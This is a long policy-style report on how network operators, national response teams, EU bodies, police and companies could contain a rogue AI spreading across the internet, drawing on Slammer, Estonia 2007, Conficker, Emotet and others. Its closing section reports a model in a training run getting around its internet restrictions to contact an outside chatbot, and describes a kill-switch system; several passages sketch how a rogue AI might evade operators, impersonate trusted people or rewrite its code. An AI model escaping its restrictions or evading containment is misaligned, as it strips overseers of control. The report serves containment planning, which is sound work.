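NSP-SEC was four months old when a worm called SQL Slammer appeared at about 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The worm fitted into a single packet, and each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. David Moore and colleagues later calculated that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. The traffic disrupted bank machines, airline bookings and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

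When the Slammer worm spread on 25 January 2003, engineers saw their links fill up and compared notes on open mailing lists. By 07:11 UTC Michael Bacarella was urging readers of Bugtraq, a security list, to block port 1434, the numbered channel through which the worm entered. Carriers and companies around the world installed that filter over the following hours. The filters came too late to prevent the initial infections, but they removed the congestion and kept infected machines from reaching new ones while administrators made repairs.

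The filter worked because few people outside a company's own network needed port 1434. It still broke some legitimate connections. Database users could no longer find their servers from outside, and a computer that happened to use 1434 as the temporary return port for an unrelated request never got a reply. Carriers would have no such port to block if a rogue AI hid in ordinary web traffic.

### Estonia, April and May 2007

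Attacks on Estonian government, news and bank websites began on 27 April 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Hillar Aarelaid ran the national CSIRT, which was about a year old. His team could list the addresses flooding Estonia with traffic, but most were in other countries, and the foreign engineers who could block them did not know him.

RIPE happened to be holding its spring meeting in Tallinn in the second week of May. The visitors included Kurtis Lindqvist of Netnod (the Swedish operator of a root server), Patrik Fältström of Cisco and Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House. Operators around the world trusted all three. As Joshua Davis reported in *Wired* that August, they met Aarelaid and vouched for him. At 23:00 on 8 May, midnight in Moscow and the start of Russia's Victory Day, traffic into Estonia rose about 200-fold. Aarelaid's team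 identified the sources, the visitors emailed the networks responsible, and those networks blocked the machines. By morning, traffic was close to normal.

Further attacks followed until 18 May, and Estonia's biggest bank went offline for more than an hour. Some Estonian organisations used cruder defences. The newspaper *Postimees*, for example, blocked all visitors from abroad, which kept it available to readers at home. The attacks were also small by later standards. The security company Arbor Networks measured the largest at around 90 megabits per second, which one good home connection can now produce.

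The case is the best evidence that the informal channel can work across borders within a night, but much depended on luck. If RIPE had met in another city that spring, Aarelaid would have had to find someone to vouch for him during the flood.

### The hijack of YouTube, February 2008

On Sunday 24 February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered YouTube blocked over a video it considered offensive. According to *The Day the YouTube Died* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008), Pakistan Telecom apparently null-routed a block of 256 YouTube addresses inside its own network, then mistakenly announced that route to PCCW, its carrier in Hong Kong, which passed it on. YouTube was announcing a larger block that included those addresses, but routers always prefer the more specific route, so YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan and was dropped there.

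The false route first appeared at 18:47:45 UTC and by 18:49:30 had reached all 97 networks that would carry it. According to RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, YouTube responded at 20:07 by announcing the same 256 addresses, which won back only part of the traffic because some routers still preferred the path to Pakistan. At 20:18 it announced two blocks of 128, which were more specific than the false route. But many networks refuse blocks that small, and only 21 of RIPE NCC's monitoring points saw one of them, while 105 saw the block of 256. Ulevitch (2008), a network operator, noted in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* that YouTube's own carriers appeared to have rejected its 20:07 announcement, apparently because of the filters that protect the internet from false routes. The problem ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated.

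The mistake spread in less than two minutes but took two and a quarter hours to undo, and YouTube announced nothing in response for the first 80 minutes. Brown and colleagues observed that most networks are too poorly connected to the routing and security community to get prompt action even when they notice a problem. They advised building contacts at neighbouring networks in advance. This was also an easy case, because the fault had one source and a single carrier could stop it.

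### The malformed message of May 2025

At about 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, large numbers of BGP connections between networks began to close. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the monitoring service bgp.tools, traced the cause to a single faulty message. One of its optional fields, which should not appear on the public internet, contained only zeros. Many routers discarded the field, as the standards recommend. Juniper routers passed it along, and Arista routers shut down the connection on which it arrived. Routing became unstable in many places, and some networks briefly lost service.

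In one incident that involved no attacker, engineers on each affected network had to work out for themselves what had happened before they could filter the message responsible or update their software. Blackhole and Flowspec requests travel over the same connections between routers. In an emergency, an unusual instruction sent to thousands of routers at once could close some of the connections that responders depend on.

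### Where the informal channel falls short

Personal trust does not scale well. FIRST's network security group had about 50 people in 2024, while more than 11,000 networks carry traffic for others. Vetting is partly responsible for the shortage of trusted members. In a 2010 discussion on NANOG's list, William Pitcock complained that newcomers found it next to impossible to meet "trusted people". The Israeli security specialist Evron replied in *NSP-SEC* (2010) that getting connected and becoming trusted was simply a process. That process produced a dependable group, but NSP-SEC closed when that generation retired. Relying on personal trust also assumes that a message from a trusted member is authentic, and an AI able to impersonate people could exploit this.

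Few Chinese or Russian carriers appear to take part. The closed lists do not publish their members, so outsiders cannot count them, but Anghel and colleagues found that most of the networks that block traffic for UTRS are in Western Europe, the United States and Brazil. NSP-SEC members built trust at meetings such as NANOG's, which few Chinese engineers attend. Three state-owned companies carry most of China's international traffic, so if nobody on a list knows an engineer at any of them, its members have no informal way to get a machine in China blocked.

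Operators can't compel each other. YouTube could not order PCCW to act, and the harshest penalty NSP-SEC could impose on a member was removal from the list.

Operators also know little about what they are blocking. A carrier's records show which addresses exchange traffic, when and how much, but most of the content is encrypted. A server running a copy of a rogue AI may look like any other customer's. Operators could detect Slammer and the Estonian floods by their volume, but they could not detect a program that sends little traffic that way. They would need a list of addresses to block from someone who could identify the program, such as the company that developed it. An AI developer that rents its computers and runs no large network would not have met NSP-SEC's conditions for membership, so, like Aarelaid, it would need an insider to vouch for it.

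### Speed and informality

Defenders of these groups reply that informality makes them fast. NSP-SEC expected its members to be able to act on a message without circulating it inside their companies, so they didn't have to wait for a manager or lawyer to approve. Greene credits the list with proving that competitors could trust each other enough to take collective action. The Estonian case supports him, since it is hard to imagine formal requests to dozens of governments producing results by morning.

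But that speed has so far depended on modest requests. An engineer can block twenty addresses on his own authority and unblock them the next day if the tip was wrong. A request to cut off a cloud company's whole address range, or a competitor's customers in another country, would go to management and probably to the lawyers. The Slammer filters were the boldest step operators took together in these cases, since they dropped a whole type of traffic for everyone. Engineers installed them at once because they could see the damage on their own networks. If a rogue AI caused no congestion, they would have no comparable evidence and would have to rely on someone else's word.

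## What do governments' own channels and cyber response plans provide?

A carrier may act on a warning from its own government when it would ignore a stranger's email. Governments have several channels for passing such warnings to each other, and some include China and Russia, which the operators' closed lists barely reach. The channels provide contacts, technical advice and, in the European Union, a route for bringing an incident to ministers. International bodies cannot order a carrier or cloud company to act. Only national authorities can, and mostly only within their own jurisdiction.

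### Links between national response teams

FIRST is the main meeting place for national CSIRTs and company teams. It has more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) lists Colombia's national team, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Google and Samsung among the members. Membership gives a team verified contacts at other teams, but FIRST sets no deadline for replying to other members and cannot require a member to act.

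FIRST membership also depends on politics. China's national team, CNCERT, joined in 2002, but FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export rules. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. One was the security company Kaspersky, which replied that the decision hurt the whole community of experts by calling trust into question (Kaspersky ICS CERT, *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension*, 2022). Both suspensions removed contacts that responders might need if a program spread through Russian networks or Huawei equipment.

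CNCERT also belongs to APCERT, a group of Asia-Pacific teams that runs a joint drill every year, so Japan's team, for example, has a regular contact in Beijing. CNCERT could probably get a Chinese carrier to block a machine if its government agreed, since the state owns the main carriers.

European teams can also share data with non-EU teams, including personal data if they meet the conditions of data protection law, according to the preamble to the EU's *NIS 2 Directive*. European courts have treated IP addresses as personal data in some circumstances, so a list of infected machines may need a legal check before it leaves the EU.

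### Contact points for police and diplomats

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has about 80 member countries. Each must keep a contact point open 24 hours a day to give "immediate assistance" in criminal investigations. The contact points give technical advice and help preserve data, gather evidence and locate suspects. They could get a foreign cloud company to keep a rented server's records before it deletes them. That would help responders identify the program, but the treaty does not oblige anyone to switch the server off. It also sets no deadline for "immediate" assistance. Neither China nor Russia has joined.

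Both have signed the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The treaty provides for a similar round-the-clock network, but no country has to staff it until 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Police in the EU have a separate emergency protocol, which provides secure channels and its own 24/7 contact points, according to ENISA's *CyLEEx19*. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

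All these police channels are meant for cases where someone may have committed a crime. A program that breaks into computers without human direction doesn't fit that description well, though police would usually open an investigation before they knew whether a person was behind it.

Governments can use the UN's directory of contact points to speak directly about a cyber incident, whether or not it is a crime. States agreed to create it in 2022, mainly to improve cooperation and make states' behaviour more predictable, according to *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. When it opened in May 2024, 92 states had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). By October 2025, more than 120 states had done so, according to Digital Watch's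 *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). Contacts can be diplomats or technical staff.

Russia takes part in the directory, and China joined the consensus that created it. According to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association, Russia's delegation called in July 2026 for a better directory and for cyber exercises under UN auspices. But participation is voluntary, and no state has to answer within a set time. Stronger rules would need every state's agreement, because the UN body now responsible for the directory works by consensus, as Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) notes with regret.

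### The EU's three levels

The EU has the most developed system, with technical, operational and political levels. The CSIRTs Network connects the national teams of the 27 member states and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law (European Union, 2022), the network's members share information about incidents. When a member asks, they also discuss a coordinated response and carry it out "where possible".

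EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, links the national authorities that manage cyber crises. Its members assess the damage from a large incident, propose measures and brief politicians. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is normally an observer but becomes a full member when a large incident threatens services that the directive covers. ENISA runs the secretariat of both networks.

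The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), known as the Cyber Blueprint, explains how the levels fit together. It was adopted in June 2025 and is not binding. Member states keep the main responsibility for responding. Each network decides for itself whether to activate, so a technical alarm does not automatically start the operational level.

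Parts of the system are unfinished. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale, without which countries may rate the same incident differently. The Council wants the EU's bodies to agree on a shared set of secure communication tools by the end of 2027. It also asks governments to prepare for crises in which the internet or telephone network fails. A rogue AI makes both tasks more urgent, because it might read responders' ordinary email, and some containment measures would cut off the responders' own communications.

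### The American plan and the cuts at CISA

The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes it as a framework for coordination along four lines of effort, including helping victims protect their systems, pursuing the attacker and providing intelligence. The plan specifies which US agency leads on what, but it does not include other countries and gives the US government no authority over foreign companies.

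CISA planned to publish a new version of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan by the end of 2024, according to its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), but released only a draft that December. The 42-page draft covers how agencies would coordinate, who would make key decisions and what would take priority, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The title page of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is marked "pre-decisional" and states that the text is not the government's final position. CISA (2024) extended the comment period to 14 February 2025, and in August 2025 its web page still described the update as a draft closed for comment. The 2016 plan was therefore still the latest final version at that point.

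The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025, falling from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400. During the government shutdown that October, staff in the division that handles its partnerships, including international ones, received layoff notices, but the law that ended the shutdown temporarily reversed them. The CVE programme gives every known software flaw a number that defenders worldwide use. In April 2025, the government renewed its contract for the programme only hours before the contract was due to lapse.

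Foreign teams were never entitled to much from CISA, and the cuts don't change that. The cuts probably do leave fewer experienced people who know their foreign counterparts and could answer a call at night. They don't directly affect the US contact point under the Budapest Convention, which belongs to the Justice Department.

| Channel | Members | Reply time required | What members undertake | China and Russia |
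|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Over 837 teams in 115 countries | None | Contacts and voluntary sharing | China's national team joined in 2002; FIRST suspended Russian members in 2022 |
| EU CSIRTs Network | Teams of the 27 EU states and the EU institutions | None between members | Share information; coordinate a response "where possible" | Neither |
| EU-CyCLONe | Cyber crisis authorities of the 27 EU states; the Commission in large incidents | None | Share information, propose measures, brief politicians | Neither |
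| US response plan | US agencies, states and companies | None towards other countries | Divides roles within the United States | Neither |
| Budapest Convention contact points | About 80 countries | "Immediate" assistance, with no limit in hours | Help criminal investigations, including by preserving data | Neither |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime contact points | About 70 signatories; not binding until 90 days after the fortieth ratification | "Immediate" assistance, with no limit in hours | Similar to Budapest | Both signed |
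| UN directory | Over 120 states | None | Voluntary contact between governments | Russia takes part; China joined the consensus that created it |

### One alert on its way to ministers

Suppose a cloud company with its main EU establishment in Belgium discovers at 09:00 on a Monday that a rogue AI has broken into its systems and is attacking customers in several countries. Under NIS2 and the Blueprint, the alert would travel as follows.

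1. By 09:00 on Tuesday, the company must send an early warning to the Belgian CSIRT. It need only say whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. By 09:00 on Wednesday, if the company used its full 24 hours, the CSIRT should reply with first comments and, if asked, advice on limiting the damage. The law says "where possible", so this limit is soft.
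3. The Belgian authorities must inform ENISA and the other affected countries "without undue delay". The law gives no number of hours.
4. By 09:00 on Thursday, the company must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity. It must include any indicators of compromise it has, meaning traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that let others recognise the program.
5. The CSIRTs Network pools the national reports and advises EU-CyCLONe on whether this may be a large-scale incident, which means that it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. This step has no time limit.
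6. EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences, proposes measures and briefs the Council, where the member states' governments meet. This step has no time limit either.
7. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate the EU's political crisis arrangements, after consulting the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, as appropriate, the affected states. It can then convene round tables to coordinate the response. Again there is no time limit.

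These limits are maximums, and several steps can overlap. The company could telephone the CSIRT within ten minutes, and the presidency could call a meeting the same afternoon. But a company that used all the time allowed would take 72 hours to hand over the traces that others need, and the break-in at Hugging Face was over in about 60 hours.

The company might also decide that it has nothing to report. The duty covers only significant incidents, which cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. If an agent rented machines under a false name, paid its bills and had not yet attacked anyone, the company could reasonably treat this as fraud rather than a significant incident. It could still report voluntarily, but authorities may handle compulsory reports first.

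The Blueprint sets only one deadline for action. Firms in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security providers that ENISA operates, should start work within 24 hours of a member state's request. They could help victims investigate and clean their systems, but hiring them doesn't give anyone the right to block traffic on another company's network.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4j

The CSIRTs Network first worked together on a real attack in May 2017. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May. ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) cites an early estimate of 190,000 infected computers in more than 150 countries. ENISA set up a task force, and the national teams used the EU's common procedures for the first time.

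The worm slowed instead because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered an unregistered domain name that he had noticed it trying to contact. He registered the name that afternoon to track infections, and copies that reached the domain turned out to stop before encrypting anything. The Commission acknowledged in the Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity* (2017) that the actions of "an individual researcher" had reduced the impact, while presenting the attack as proof of the value of cooperation. The network was only a few months old, and its warnings may have led administrators to install Microsoft's patch sooner. But it had no power to stop the worm comparable to registering the domain, which Hutchins could do without anyone's permission.

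NotPetya, a destructive program that resembled ransomware, followed on 27 June. ENISA's *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017) praises the teams for exchanging information promptly and securely, but this is the agency's assessment of its own network, and it gives no times. The teams shared information to help each country respond better at home, and by then many victims had already lost their systems.

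The response to the Log4j flaw shows how quickly the network becomes active. Log4j is a free software component that thousands of programs use to keep records. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code. The network began following the problem on Friday 10 December, according to ENISA's *Log4j vulnerability* (2022), and held its first call and raised its alert level on Monday 13 December. Over the next month its members met four times, ran two surveys and helped update a list of vulnerable software that the Dutch national team maintained. They returned to normal on 12 January, having seen no large-scale or cross-border incident. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also issued joint guidance on how to find and update affected software, The Record reports.

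The list was useful to anyone who had to repair the flaw, and individual countries were already issuing advice over the weekend. But three days is a long time to wait for a joint call about a program that copies itself. If the copies doubled every two days, their number would nearly triple in that time.

### Exercises and connection tests

The EU's main cyber exercise is Cyber Europe. Its 2016 scenario was so similar to WannaCry that ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2016* calls it an excellent preparation for the real attack. In the latest edition, on 10 and 11 June, more than 5,000 people dealt with simulated attacks on ports and railways, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026). In the scenario, ships nearly collided, cross-border trains stopped and ransomware disabled ticket offices. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority, which chaired EU-CyCLONe during the exercise, reports in its own *Cyber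 Europe 2026* (2026) that it coordinated cooperation at operational and political level. Participants also came from Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU's first cyber defence test* (2026).

This exercise was the first EU-wide test of the Blueprint, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026), and the first Cyber Europe in which players practised calling on the Reserve. ENISA promised after-action reports on the weaknesses it found. The scenario resembles a rogue AI crisis in that several countries were hit at once and had to share what they knew. But a rogue AI running quietly would be harder to notice than stopped trains, and ENISA's account mentions no attempt to get telecom carriers in several countries to block the same machines together.

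Cyber Storm, CISA's counterpart exercise, rehearses the American response plan. Twelve other countries joined the third edition in 2010. The ninth, in April 2024, simulated attacks on cloud services used by the food and farming industry and involved more than 2,000 people. Cloud services are closer to the rogue AI case than ports and railways are. As in Europe, though, the participants knew when the exercise would take place and had set aside the time.

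The UN has tested only whether its directory works. It scheduled a first "ping", a test message that contacts are asked to answer, for 10 June 2024. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reports that most states took part and that the UN planned a simulation for early 2025. UNIDIR (2023) studied existing contact networks and found that only a few of the offices running them measured how long members took to respond. It advised asking regularly for updated contact details. A prompt reply would show that someone reads the messages, but not that this person could reach a carrier's engineers on a Sunday or had permission to ask them for anything.

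### Who can order a company to act

Under the European Union's directive, national authorities must be able to give "essential" companies binding instructions, with deadlines, on measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident. These companies include large cloud providers and most sizeable carriers. Authorities normally have to let a company comment first, but they can skip this when immediate action is necessary.

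A carrier answers to every member state in which it provides services, whereas a cloud company answers to the state of its main EU establishment. Germany could therefore instruct a French carrier about its German network. If the Belgian cloud company in the example ran the program on machines in Frankfurt, Germany would have to ask Belgium to act. Under this law, Germany could take measures against the company itself only if Belgium asked for its help.

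Belgium could refuse the request only if it lacked the competence to help, if the help requested was disproportionate to its supervisory tasks, or if complying would harm its essential security interests. It would have to consult the German authority before refusing. Of these arrangements, this comes closest to a cross-border order, but Belgium would still issue the order itself, and the directive sets no deadline for doing so.

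It is fairly clear that an authority could tell a cloud company to stop an intruder on the company's own machines. It is less clear that an authority could make a carrier block traffic to somebody else's machines, because the article mainly concerns a company's own security. The directive also takes effect only through national laws, and in May 2025 the Commission warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully written it into theirs. The 19 included Ireland and Luxembourg, where the largest American cloud companies have their European headquarters.

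Outside the EU, none of the channels in the table gives a government even this indirect route to a foreign company. American officials could ask Singapore's national team to have a server switched off, and the team could pass the request to the company that owns the server. The team would need its own legal power to compel the company, and no treaty would oblige it to use that power.

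## Why do cloud and security companies often respond first?

A national response team usually learns of an attack when somebody reports it. A company that makes antivirus software may already have the malicious file because a customer's computer sent it in automatically. The company can then protect its customers in every country at once, without asking a foreign government for anything.

### What companies can see and change

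Telemetry is data that products send to their maker about what is happening on them. If an antivirus program reports an unfamiliar file on a laptop in Warsaw, its maker can look for the same file on machines in Jakarta and Lima within minutes. Microsoft says it analyses more than 100 trillion security signals a day. A national CSIRT has no comparable view because it depends mostly on what organisations in its own country choose to report.

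Companies can also act on what they see. Antivirus makers send out new detection rules several times a day, and customers agree to receive them when they install the product. Cloud companies' terms let them suspend accounts used for attacks. Because a customer in Brazil has accepted those terms, the company can stop the customer's machines without a treaty with Brazil. Local law still applies, though, and may limit what the company can do at another government's request.

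A company has this reach only over its own customers. It has to ask a foreign registry to block a domain name, and the largest test of what such requests can achieve began in 2008.

### Conficker, the closest precedent

Conficker was a Windows worm that could download new versions of itself, so the effort to contain it is the closest precedent for containing self-updating code. The two main accounts both rely heavily on participants' judgement of their own work. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm. Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) gives a chronology from inside ICANN.

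The worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. Estimates of infected machines ranged from five to fifteen million.

If infected machines always look for instructions at the same address, defenders can block it. Conficker avoided this with a domain-generation algorithm, a formula that turns the date into a list of meaningless domain names. It worked like this:

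1. Each day, every infected machine calculated the same 250 names under five endings, including .com and .org.
2. The worm's author ran the same formula, knew the names in advance and had to register only one of them.
3. The machines tried the names and downloaded any program they found there.
4. They ran the program only if it carried the author's digital signature, so nobody else could take over the botnet by registering a name.

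Every copy of the worm contained the formula, so researchers who took one apart could calculate the domain names for any future date and register them first. They could then point the names at a sinkhole and count the infected machines that connected.

The security company FireEye had tried this a few weeks earlier against Srizbi, a spam botnet. FireEye kept control for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford the names and the criminals took the botnet back. Against Conficker, a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the cost. Six days later, people from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the operators of the five endings met in Atlanta during a DNS security conference. The operators agreed to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees. By 12 February, when Microsoft announced the coalition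 and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author, the group had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. But the worm had been spreading for more than ten weeks before the Atlanta meeting.

A second version, released in late December, also used .cn, China's domain ending. The group expected difficulty, but the Chinese registry agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked all the names. According to some analysts, it took over names that belonged to other people without checking them. But China kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused friction. Still, China cooperated on a narrow technical request that blamed no government, when the operators' closed lists had few Chinese members.

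### Fifty thousand names a day

The author responded quickly with a new version, Conficker C, which researchers found within about three weeks of Microsoft's announcement. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across roughly 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to countries. Each machine would try only 500 of the names, so if the group missed one, the author could reach about 1% of the machines carrying that version that day, compared with every machine that tried that day's names under the older versions.

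ICANN now had a few weeks to enlist more than 100 registries, which it had never attempted before. It had little authority over most of them because, as SecurityWeek explained, country registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and often have to follow local law. Piscitello found that some contact details were wrong or led to someone who couldn't make decisions. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and even a one-day delay matters when the list changes daily. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The group wrote a briefing for the registries, and ICANN sent each one its own list of names. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes similar "go packs" for internet providers.

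The vast majority of the registries cooperated, and 1 April passed quietly. But in March the group had failed to register two or three domain names, mostly through human error, which helped the author upgrade machines from older versions to Conficker C. Nearly a million computers switched in all.

Conficker C had a second way to update, which blocking domain names could not stop. Infected machines could find each other and share programs directly. In early April the author used this peer-to-peer system to spread a new version, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software designed to frighten users into paying. The new version deleted itself on 3 May and left Conficker C in place. Several researchers suspected that the author had rented the botnet to another criminal group.

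### What the group did and did not contain

The author released nothing after that, and nearly all the members whom The Rendon Group interviewed credited the working group with preventing a serious attack. They may be right, but nobody publicly identified the author or established the botnet's purpose. The publicity may have scared the author off, and some people thought Conficker had always been a decoy.

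The clean-up went badly, and one member called it an "absolute failure". Piscitello cites an estimate of seven million machines still infected in October 2009. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found nearly a million infected machines six years after defenders had sinkholed the botnet. The infections have outlasted the criminals' interest, and *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes companies that still discover old ones when they finally start monitoring their industrial networks.

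The effort also wore people out, as many members worked on it at night and at weekends, on top of full-time jobs. The mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some feared that Conficker's author was reading it. Some country registries eventually stopped blocking names for Conficker C because of the cost or doubts about their legal position. ICANN later created a fast way to waive registries' contractual duties in an emergency. It also proposed a permanent response centre for the DNS, which never opened. Disspain, who ran Australia's registry, suspected that ICANN had published its Conficker report partly to justify that proposal.

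A rogue AI would probably be harder to contain in this way. The group could register Conficker's domain names months ahead because a fixed formula produced them. If an agent chose where to communicate as it went along, defenders would have no list to calculate. Conficker's author took weeks to answer each countermeasure, whereas an agent that writes its own code might need hours.

### Emotet, where the police led

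Emotet was a botnet that spread through email attachments and sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. US prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. In the last week of January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over its servers. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation.

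Unlike the Conficker volunteers, the police could search premises, seize servers and lawfully use Emotet's update system. German police prepared a replacement program that contacted only servers under police control, and the infected machines downloaded it as a normal Emotet update. The program removed Emotet from those machines on 25 April. The volunteers could not have done the same even with a court's permission, because Conficker accepted only programs that its author had signed.

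German investigators had opened their Emotet case in August 2018, nearly two and a half years before the raids. Emotet was back by mid-November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies of it.

More recent operations combine police powers with companies' skills. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* reproduces the US Justice Department's announcement of an operation in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania against Sality, a botnet whose machines pass messages directly to each other, as Conficker C's did. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike carried out a peer-to-peer sinkhole, placing defenders' machines among the infected ones so that the botnet's machines would communicate with them. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tells network owners about infections, also took part. It does similar work after other police operations. Shadowserver's *News & Insights*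 reports that police obtained almost 30 million stolen credentials in a June 2026 operation and let Shadowserver pass some of the data to the people who could repair the affected computers.

Defenders may have to keep a sinkhole running for years. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that Germany sinkholed the servers of BADBOX, a botnet of household devices, in December 2024. Researchers described its successor three months later, and Shadowserver has since sinkholed nearly three million devices.

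### Microsoft in Ukraine

On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers began erasing data on computers in Ukraine with a program that Microsoft named FoxBlade. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company alerted the Ukrainian government immediately and, within three hours of discovering the program, updated its antivirus service, Defender, to detect it. The New York Times reported that Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, then asked Microsoft to share the details with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries.

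By comparison, the EU's CSIRTs Network held its first call about Log4j three days after it began following the problem. But Smith's three-hour figure comes from Microsoft itself and counts from the company's discovery, not from the first infection. ESET, a Slovak security company, found the same program on hundreds of Ukrainian machines that day, so the rules came too late for some victims. The rules also recognised a particular program, so an AI that rewrote its code for each new machine could force defenders to start again, unless they found some behaviour that all the versions shared.

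Microsoft had also prepared. It had found another destructive program in Ukraine in January and set up a secure line to Ukrainian officials. A week before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law to let government data leave the country's own data centres, and Microsoft helped move some of it to data centres elsewhere in Europe. The company openly supported Ukraine, which was easy to defend in this case. But a government on the other side of a future conflict might remember that support when an American company offered to clean its computers.

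### The case against relying on companies

Companies answer to their customers, shareholders and regulators, but nobody appoints them to protect the internet as a whole. The Conficker group took down websites without regulatory oversight. The Rendon Group says that the few owners of legitimate sites who complained got them back promptly, though that information comes from the people who made the decisions. A mistake could do far more damage when one company acts on millions of computers at once, as CrowdStrike did with a faulty update in July 2024. Companies can also stop helping, and one member described the Conficker group as "a coalition of the willing" in which nobody could force anyone to do anything.

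Commercial interests also get in the way. Some security firms sinkhole domain names so they can sell clean-up services to the owners of the infected machines that connect to them. The Conficker group stored its data at Georgia Tech because competing firms would trust a university more than each other. A company may also be slow to notice its own failures. In June 2023 the US State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice that Chinese hackers were reading email hosted by Microsoft, thanks to more detailed logs that it paid extra for. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. After the attack, Microsoft made those logs available to more customers.

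A company must also obey its home government. For example, in February 2025 Donald Trump authorised sanctions against people who worked for the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

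Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both accounts, Khan lost access, but they differ on how far the decision was Microsoft's. The company told the New York Times that it had acted in consultation with the court. It also said that it had since changed its policy and had left the accounts of four judges running after Washington sanctioned them in June. The court was evidently not satisfied. Handelsblatt reported in October that it planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

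Governments can restrict foreign companies too. In 2024 the United States, for security reasons, banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software and, from the end of September, barred the Russian company from sending updates to American customers. The ban also means Kaspersky could not protect American computers from a new worm even if it detected the worm first.

### AI developers as responders

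Developers already use their control over models on their own servers to stop abuse. In November 2025 Anthropic said hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations worldwide. The company banned their accounts over ten days as it worked out the extent of the operation.

OpenAI built a faster way to shut down its models after failing to stop one promptly. In September 2026, a model in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

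OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identification number. When a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. A stop order withdraws that authorisation. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that keeps requests from overwhelming the system. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

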